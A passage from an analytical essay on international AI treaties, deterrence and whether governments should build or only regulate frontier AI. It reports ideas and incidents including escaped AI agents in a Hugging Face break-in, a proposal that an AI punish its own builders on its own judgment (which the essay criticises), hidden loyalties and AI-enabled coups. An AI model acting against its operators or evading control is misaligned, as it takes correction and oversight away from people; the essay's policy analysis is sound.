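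| 20 percent risk | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 50, 50 | −80, 0 |
| A races | 0, −80 | −40, −40 |

If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, and no penalty is needed. But if B races, A still prefers to race, since the danger exists anyway and A might at least win. Each country therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 44 percent likely to do so.

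A treaty needs punishment to work if the risk is below 10 percent, but above that, good evidence that the other side is complying can be enough.

#### Whose estimate of the risk?

Governments act on the risks they believe in, so persuading them of the danger can partly substitute for enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence today would be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would keep a treaty out of fear for their own lives. It accepts that a reckless government might gamble if it instead saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

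The argument holds if leaders believe its premise, but many don't. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5 percent. Washington would keep the treaty if Beijing did, but Beijing would gain by cheating, and Washington would know that. A treaty between them would need penalties designed to deter the less worried side.

#### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that two racers create no more danger than one. If each added an independent 20 percent risk, the combined risk would be 36 percent, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced (a payoff of −80 instead of −112). At 5 percent each, racing would still be the better choice.

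It also treats a decision to cheat as an immediate win, but the other side may notice and catch up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an agreement depends on how much cheating improves a country's chance of winning. At a 5 percent risk, the cheat in the game needs a better than 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Verification can therefore help even if it never leads to formal punishment, because a cheat who must work slowly and in secret is less likely to win.

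Real governments also have more than two possible moves, face more than one rival and can't measure the risk. Their leaders may care about winning the next election or staying in power. The game doesn't include the benefits people would lose during a long halt, and that loss could make mutual restraint worth less than 50.

### The shrinking time to respond

Even a detected violation does harm if it is discovered too late. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this with a more detailed model of a leader and a follower six months behind. Both pause, then the follower secretly restarts.

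A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than the original gap because the follower had been making most of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and total computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret project, they would find one that began with the pause before it caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year later.

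Faster detection costs more, and at some point a country would rather race than pay for it. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never work. A promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend cooperation in the main example to more than 25 months.

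Gan picked the values for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The dates also depend on the assumption that briefly overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his simulation, the follower that overtakes still doesn't reach the highest level of AI first, because the leader restarts and passes it.

The reason the window shrinks is more certain than the dates. If a treaty halts training but lets chip production continue, as the MIRI draft does, a later breakout becomes faster unless governments also cap production or improve detection every year.

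Gan's model also shows the difference between deterring a violation and preventing one. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Other governments would want much better odds against a danger that threatens everyone.

### Sanctions and sabotage

Scher and colleagues propose responding to a violation first with diplomacy, sanctions and travel bans, then with action to disrupt the project if those fail. Sanctions would work best against a country that depends on others for chips, because its project would fall behind without new processors, memory or chipmaking machines.

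Sanctions are much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each can veto UN Security Council sanctions and retaliate against the other's economy. Sanctions also work slowly, and a government that expects superintelligence within a year may decide to put up with them. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under two decades of UN sanctions.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow military force as a last resort and cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a powerful country will sometimes attack a weaker one to delay a dangerous technology, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone would bomb a data center in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

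#### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seems close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can threaten to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Knowing this, the country holds back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive.

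Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that countries already have the means and the motive to threaten rivals with sabotage, and that careful rules could keep the situation stable. They say they aren't calling for attacks. Threatened sabotage has an advantage over a treaty, since a country can use it against a rival that refuses to sign one.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project works only if the project can be seen and reached. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to harden its data centers, move them underground or spread them out. Barnett and Scher think the threats could slow AI development, but they rate the risk of war as high.

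*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence is temporary and possibly unstable, and that it is unclear whether it would reduce the overall danger from misaligned AI. Careful safety work is difficult in a rushed project under constant attack. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could help, because a government might mistake escaped AI agents for the start of the sabotage.

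Nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, because everyone can recognize a nuclear explosion. With AI, each government would have to guess how close its rival was to a decisive system, and would be tempted to strike early if it thought it would soon be too late. An agreement on what counts as a threatening project would make mistaken sabotage less likely, but it would need much of the same monitoring as a treaty.

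#### Punishment by the AI itself

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that a future AI system could act as the enforcer. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who builds superintelligence in breach of a shared rule should lose more than they gain. The AI system would learn about the agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the rule-breakers who built it, or even punish them.

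The threat wouldn't have to be certain. In the game with a 5 percent risk, a country stops gaining from racing alone once it thinks the chance that its AI would withhold the whole prize is above 26 percent. A public statement is also easy to make, and it could strengthen any other agreement.

Manheim admits that the system might disregard earlier promises and obey the people who built it. He argues that a system that ignores widely accepted rules would be too untrustworthy to build, and he hopes most governments would see this. But a government willing to cheat would probably trust its own engineers to make the system obedient.

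The idea also conflicts with the purpose of the red lines, because an AI that punishes its operators on its own judgment, and that they can't stop, is itself a case of loss of control. Developers who train a system to accept correction would be training it not to do what Manheim wants. His statement might make a nervous leader hesitate, but it can't replace inspectors.

### Bombs, germs and ozone

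Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies before, with very different results. Three treaties are especially useful for comparison:

| Treaty | What inspectors or scientists can measure | Why countries comply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them | Security, access to civilian technology, fear of sanctions or attack | Some countries stayed out; others cheated or left |
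| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Very little; it has no inspectors | Disgust at the weapons and doubts about their military use | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production, trade and the gases in the atmosphere | Substitutes, aid and limits on trade with outsiders | Some illegal production, later detected |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a system of chip controls. Inspectors count nuclear material because nobody can make a bomb without it, and it is hard to produce in secret. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty, alliances and American pressure all helped keep the number down.

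The failures of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are relevant to an AI treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while they were checking its declared sites. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI treaty would need a long notice period for withdrawal, or a country could prepare legally and then leave.

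Chips are easier to count than uranium in one way, because so few factories make them. But a chip becomes more useful as training methods improve, which doesn't happen with uranium. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the MIRI draft would also make the strongest powers stop, so it is more like the Cold War agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles. Those agreements let each side monitor the other by satellite and banned interference with the satellites. Satellite monitoring was possible partly because missile silos are large and stay in one place.

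The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when small laboratories can do forbidden work and nobody has the right to inspect them. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty, then expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak killed dozens in 1979, but they learned how big the program was from a scientist who defected ten years later. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Opponents of AI inspections could make the same arguments. A ban on AI research would be similarly hard to verify, so whistleblowers deserve more attention, even though they are of little technical interest.

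The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. Every country has joined. Members couldn't trade in the chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost customers and supplies. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make countries want to join and comply.

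Verification helped as well. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and later measurements showed that much of it came from eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Air measurements can't detect a forbidden training run, so an AI treaty would have to depend more on chip records and informants.

Rewards for joining are easier to copy. Belfield's chip agreement and the MIRI draft both offer members access to chips. But companies could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals with other products and keep selling refrigerators, whereas nothing could replace superintelligence if it is as valuable as its developers hope. Existing models and specialized medical systems could provide some of the benefits lost in a halt, and the more useful they are, the less a government has to gain by cheating.

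Fear also helped to produce some of these treaties. The Cuban Missile Crisis came six years before the nuclear treaty, and British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol. Chatham House expects that lasting rules on AI may also emerge only in response to a crisis. If governments wait for one before funding the missing verification technology, they will at first have to rely on inspectors, informants and switching off the power.

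## What speaks for governments building frontier AI themselves?

The main attraction of a government project, meaning frontier AI development that a state owns or directs, is that the government would already have the training records and could order its own staff to stop a dangerous run. A treaty inspector would have to infer what a company was training from chips, power meters and informants. But people use the term for very different arrangements, and in some of them the government would have no say over training.

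### Who would control the model?

| Form | Who controls the model? | Who could halt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization of existing companies | The government, as owner | The president or the agency in charge |
| One government-directed project with private contractors | The government sets the goals; companies do much of the work | The project's leaders, or a board if the law gives it that power |
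| Equity stake | The company | The company; the government only if it has enough votes |
| Golden share, which carries a special veto | The company | The company, or the government on matters the veto covers |
| Allied public-private partnership | Mainly the US government, in Belfield's version | The US government; allies can withdraw |
| International laboratory | A council of member states | The council, under its voting rules |
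| Public model beside private ones | A public agency | The agency, but only for its own model |

Nationalization would give a government the most control and probably cost the most. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19 (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*). A funding round in March valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). Buying both at those prices would cost about $2.35 trillion, roughly a third of what the US federal government spends in a year. A government could try to seize them without paying, but Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition.

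A government-directed project could avoid the purchase. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that, on a literal reading, the act also lets him direct scarce computing power to one project and leave too little for anyone else to train frontier models. Whether he could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Fortune, as quoted by SoylentNews, described this as "a sort of soft nationalization."

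How much control an equity stake gives a government depends on its voting power. The 5 percent stake OpenAI proposed giving the US government would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Altman reportedly wanted all the leading AI companies to hand over the same share (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Stakes of that size would bring in money but wouldn't let officials stop a training run. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock to a public fund with voting rights and board seats (Daily Maverick, 2026, *Crossed Wires*). That fund might have enough votes to stop a training run.

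Foreign governments already own parts of frontier developers. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment firm MGX has put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Singapore's sovereign fund owns about 1 percent of Anthropic. Holdings this small would not normally let either investor halt a model.

A golden share could be a cheaper way to get that power. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for shares that let a government veto company decisions when public safety is at risk. A veto over releases alone wouldn't have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the veto would have to extend to training and internal use.

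Belfield models his allied partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and US allies share the cost in return for access. He prefers this to an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics center, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

The program of Italy's Five Star Movement calls for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that this confuses state-run AI with technological sovereignty, which means keeping data and security under Italian control. Private Italian or European companies could provide that sovereignty too. Building a public model also wouldn't let Italy stop anyone else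 from building one.

### Protecting models from theft

The security argument depends on three premises: that stolen weights are dangerous, that companies can't keep them from foreign spies, and that a government could. The first is hard to dispute, since nobody can take back a stolen copy.

Decent evidence supports the second premise. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. In 2024, Belfield reported that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a leading intelligence agency. Companies may have improved since. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that keeping out the most capable attackers may be impossible without government help.

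But a government can help secure frontier AI without owning it. An intelligence agency could vet a company's staff and guard its data centers while the company kept building the model. Governments also lose secrets. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, passed on the design that the Soviet Union copied for its first bomb. A single government site would give thieves fewer targets, but one successful theft there could expose all of the country's frontier AI work.

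### Ending the race between companies

In the earlier example of two competing companies, each could take $20 billion of business from the other by releasing a risky model first. If one owner held both companies, an early release would only move that money from one to the other. The owner would still face the risk of an accident, so it would do better to wait. This is the best economic argument for merging the developers into one project.

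A government project reduces competition only if it replaces its domestic rivals. If a government starts its own laboratory and leaves the companies alone, it adds another competitor. Foreign developers remain in either case. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and that a secure national project could use a lead over China to gain time for safety work.

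How much extra time the project would have for alignment work depends on the lead. If MIRI's estimate of about six months still holds, the project would have much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Trump's estimate of at least a year would come closer.

A government may also start a project with no intention of waiting. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Barnett and Scher examine a scenario, based partly on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing, in which the United States runs a national project. They expect central safeguards to make misuse by outsiders less likely, but they rate the risk of losing control as high, the same as for continued private development.

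### Profit and public consent

A company that releases a risky model early bears only part of the expected harm, $10 billion out of $100 billion in the earlier example. A government that counted all the harm to its population would need a much larger benefit before releasing the same model.

Officials don't bear that harm personally, though, and they have other reasons to hurry. NASA had no profit motive, but its managers were under pressure to keep to the launch schedule when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The launch went ahead after engineers at a contractor had warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, and seven people died. A government building AI wouldn't need to rush for profit, but a promise to beat China could easily replace that pressure.

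Ackerman doesn't trust the owners with what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. In his view, this would permit AI to harm up to 50 people at a time. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller disasters legal. His concern about the owners' motives is better supported, since Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors who expect a return three weeks after his article appeared.

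Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks nationalization might suit the AI companies very well. He accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of talking about government involvement to escape lawsuits, for example over copyright, and to shore up their finances as free open-weight models take business from them. He predicts that many of Palantir's clients will sue the AI companies unless they are nationalized. Karp isn't calling for nationalization himself, and Palantir has its own interest in the argument, since it sells software to governments. Il Foglio points out that neither Amodei nor Altman mentioned nationalization when they called for more state involvement.

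Karp has still found a real problem. People can sue the US federal government only where Congress has allowed it, so a takeover could remove the threat of lawsuits along with the profit motive. Before taking over a company, Congress would have to decide who pays for past and future harm.

The democratic argument is that people should have a say in technology that could transform their lives. Nobody elected the executives who now decide, whereas voters can remove a government. But voters can judge only what they know about, and during the Second World War the US government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, most of the Cabinet and the vice president. An AI project secret enough to resist spies would also be hard for voters to supervise, and people in other countries would have no vote.

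Kalash argues that small, non-voting public stakes could make AI companies more legitimate by sharing their profits. But a citizen who received a dividend would still have no say over how much risk the company took.

### The power to stop

A regulator who wants to stop a company may need evidence, a hearing and a court's approval, and the order may expire. The head of a government project could stop its work immediately and for as long as necessary.

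This advantage is smaller than it looks. The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when its June export-control order took two of the company's models out of use. OpenAI had full legal power to stop its own agents in July, but the people in charge didn't know what the agents were doing. A government that had taken over the same laboratory, with the same monitoring, would probably have found out just as late.

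### Belfield's seven criteria

Belfield compares private companies, a national project and an allied project on seven criteria. He ranks each from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Criterion | What it means | Companies | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Spies and thieves can't take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
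| Safe | Nobody deploys the model until rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race tempts developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It is unlikely to cause instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The developer is unlikely to use AI to manipulate or control people | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

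Adding up the ranks gives 16 for companies, 16 for a national project and 10 for an allied one. These totals are crude, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Still, Belfield's ratings support an allied project and give no clear reason to prefer a national project to private companies. He calls the question a major debate and doesn't claim to settle it.

The safety rating matters most for loss of control. Belfield ranks the allied project first because it would train models at one site, include several decision-makers and have a clear lead over its rivals. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting the others. The data centers would be in the United States, with American security staff.

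If the Netherlands thought a training run was too dangerous, it could leave the allied project and stop exporting ASML's chipmaking machines. That would reduce the supply of chips for later models, but it wouldn't switch off chips already installed in Texas, and a run that takes a few months would finish before the shortage affected it. In an emergency, then, the project would be about as safe as Washington chose to make it. It would still have some advantage over a national project, because more governments would know about each run and Washington would have to explain itself to them. But it would rank first among the options only if allies could veto a run.

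Belfield also ranks a national project above companies on safety, but the events of 2026 cast doubt on that ranking. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while Trump has refused to slow down. A national project might be more careful under another president, but one that began soon would answer to Trump until January 2029.

### What governments are building now

The United States already has a program that officials compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Energy Department runs it. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the program's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of US research and development within a decade, and he says the country spends $1 trillion a year on it.

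The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that 12 of the projects recently shared $159 million. One will simulate a fusion device, another will design chips that work in extreme cold, and a third will expand a database of RNA structures. None of the 12 is an attempt to train a general-purpose model that could compete with the leading ones.

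About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Anthropic raised more than ten times the combined amount when it went public. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil has also had to deny reports that his office is taking money from other research, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

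Genesis is therefore mostly a customer and partner of frontier developers. Companies bring the models and much of the computing power, and the national laboratories bring scientists and equipment. The government can use the resulting inventions, but the research teams typically own them.

Other governments mostly pay for infrastructure or support companies. Kalash lists the EU's planned AI "gigafactories," India's public computing program and investments by Gulf sovereign funds. Switzerland has gone further and built a public model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per fragment. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a sixteenth of the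 American threshold. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a capable language model, but not that it can keep up with companies spending tens of billions of dollars.

None of these programs amounts to frontier development, so there is no direct evidence yet of whether a government would do it more safely.

### What a safe government project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a US government project to centralize AGI development less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should pursue one. Her answers, which draw on interviews with experts, show that public ownership alone provides little safety.

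The leaders would have to hear about danger in time. She would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased training compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With a reporting duty, the leaders of OpenAI's July security investigation might have learned about the message board that colleagues had noticed in May.

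Somebody would also need the power to act on the warning. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both engineers and leaders trigger an emergency pause. The project couldn't move to its next stage without a safety case, and a board of technical experts would have to approve new training runs. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people in charge of reducing the risk weren't the only ones measuring it.

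The project would end the domestic race only if Congress also stopped private companies from training comparable models or held them to the same limits. To slow the international race, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop ways of verifying agreements with other countries and to keep open the option of giving up on AGI if nobody can build it safely.

That last condition conflicts with the reason a government is most likely to start such a project. If Congress adopted the 2024 commission's goal of racing to AGI, the project's leaders would fail at their official task every time they paused. The law that created the project would have to make stopping an acceptable result and protect the jobs of people who vote to stop.

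## Why do others say the state should referee and not build?

Nearly every safeguard that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government project would operate inside the government. The board, the auditors and the risk team would ultimately answer to the same president and Congress that ordered the project. People who want the state only to referee doubt that this would work, and they can cite an American agency that tried something similar for twenty years.

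### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, the US government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, which it ran through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The AEC then had to make weapons, encourage companies to build reactors, and protect the public from them. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible." Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work. According to another history, published by the NRC, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

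An early application shows how the duties conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was much more complex than an ordinary reactor. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported internally that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Its rules let a company start building while safety questions were open, as long as it settled them before loading fuel. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the public wasn't harmed.

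The AEC was under pressure to show results. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the agency build six pilot reactors itself. The bill's supporters said America was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One AEC commissioner had already spoken of a "nuclear power race," and another feared that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry. Officials make similar arguments about AI and China today.

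The AEC tried to solve the problem internally by putting its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moving them to a different site in 1963, but critics still thought its safety rules were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC got the safety work, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department got the rest.

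Separation didn't make nuclear power safe. About half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. The NRC licenses private reactors, but the Energy Department still largely regulates safety at its own nuclear weapons plants, a gap that matters for government-built AI. Congress created an independent board to oversee those plants in 1988, but it can only make recommendations.

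The conflict over the Detroit reactor arose because the government was promoting an industry, which a government can do without building anything. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department evaluate frontier models, although the same department runs the Genesis Mission with the companies that make those models. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

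### Do public bodies break more rules?

The AEC is only one case. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), Konisky and Teodoro looked for a general pattern by comparing public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. They expected the public facilities to break the rules more often, for two reasons.

Complying with regulations is politically harder for a public body. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one may have to persuade elected officials to raise rates.

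Punishment also works less well on public agencies than on private companies. Taxpayers, whom the regulator is supposed to protect, pay the agency's fines, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the agency. Konisky and Teodoro point out that environmental officials could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies can turn to political allies, too. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam.

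The study used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. It also covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for differences such as past violations, local poverty and the US state where each facility operated.

| Outcome | Public compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant? |
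|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation in a given year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Number of health violations by water utilities | 14% higher | Yes |
| Number of water testing and reporting violations | 29% higher | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
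| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make the differences look bigger than they are. In an average year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, that difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

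#### How much of this applies to AI?

Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal. A national AI project with the president's support might have little of the difficulty paying for compliance that a town has when it can't raise its water rates.

The difficulty of punishing a government project would probably matter more. An official who hesitates to fine a county hospital will be even more reluctant to stop a project that the president calls vital to national security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the same double standard in data protection, where regulators can impose huge fines on companies for data breaches while federal agencies lose sensitive data with few consequences for the officials responsible.

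The study counts routine violations, so it can't show whether public ownership makes a rare catastrophe more likely. Some private companies may be just as hard to punish as public agencies. A regulator might not dare to shut down a developer worth more than a trillion dollars if the armed forces depended on its models. But the regulator could still fine the company without taking money from taxpayers, and customers could move to a competitor.

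Konisky and Teodoro cite a 1977 essay in which James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily management in private hands. On that view, someone who wants strict AI rules has a reason to oppose nationalization even if they distrust the companies.

### What rivals would conclude

A government project could also alarm other countries. Supporters of an American crash program usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and ask what a rival would do.

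Suppose Washington starts the project and Beijing believes it will succeed. Success would mean that China's nuclear weapons no longer protect the country. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China can keep up, and the American lead shrinks. If American security prevents the theft, China may consider attacking the data centers before the system is finished. Better security therefore protects the lead but makes war more likely.

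Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no one to race.
- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely because the project would need so many chips, so much power and so many researchers.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety.

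They also cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. A game is weak evidence of what real governments would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more specifically that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Much of this argument applies to private developers too. If an American company were about to build superintelligence, Beijing would know that Washington could take control of it. A government project mainly adds a clear statement of intent. A company can claim that it only wants customers. The 2024 congressional commission proposed a program with the official goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which would be hard to explain as harmless. However, a single public project might be easier to include in a treaty than several competing companies.

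Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government might rationally build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it could get the Chinese risk below 10 percent, which Katzke and Futerman think a treaty with inspections could do. They believe that each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, as in the version of the earlier game with a 20 percent risk. An American crash program would raise the Chinese risk if it led China to speed up.

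### Who could seize power?

Even if a government project stayed under control, it might give its leaders too much power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country. They note in the summary that even dictators now depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken this protection.

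Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. A few people could keep exclusive access to the systems best at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A government project could put all of them in one chain of command. A private chief executive might also seize power, but would start without control of the military.

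#### One project or several?

Several independent projects could keep each other in check. Suppose each of five projects has a 2 percent chance of being captured by would-be dictators. The chance that at least one is captured is almost 10 percent, about five times the risk with a single project. But whoever captured one of the five would still face the other four, instead of having no rivals. Having several projects is therefore safer against coups if their systems are about equally strong and the other four would resist.

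People who mainly fear tyranny may prefer several projects to one, but separate projects are harder to guard and more likely to race, so people who mainly fear losing control of AI may prefer a single project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as high for a US national project and medium for continued private development, based on their own judgment.

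Supporters of a government project can reply that the law could limit the power of the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare a response to internal power grabs. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and sharing frontier systems among several parties, all of which a public project could adopt. But they also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if the government had merged them all.

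### What the public wouldn't see

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from Hugging Face, outside investigators and journalists. If the agents had come from a classified government laboratory, officials could have kept the records secret and limited the investigation to people with security clearances, and Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it.

Katzke and Futerman expect that a government racing to build superintelligence would work in secret and without public input. Outside scientists couldn't check its safety claims. Secrecy would also make it harder to convince a rival that the project had stopped.

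Private companies keep secrets too, as METR's limited access to OpenAI showed. A government also has watchdogs that companies lack, such as inspectors general and congressional committees that can see classified material.

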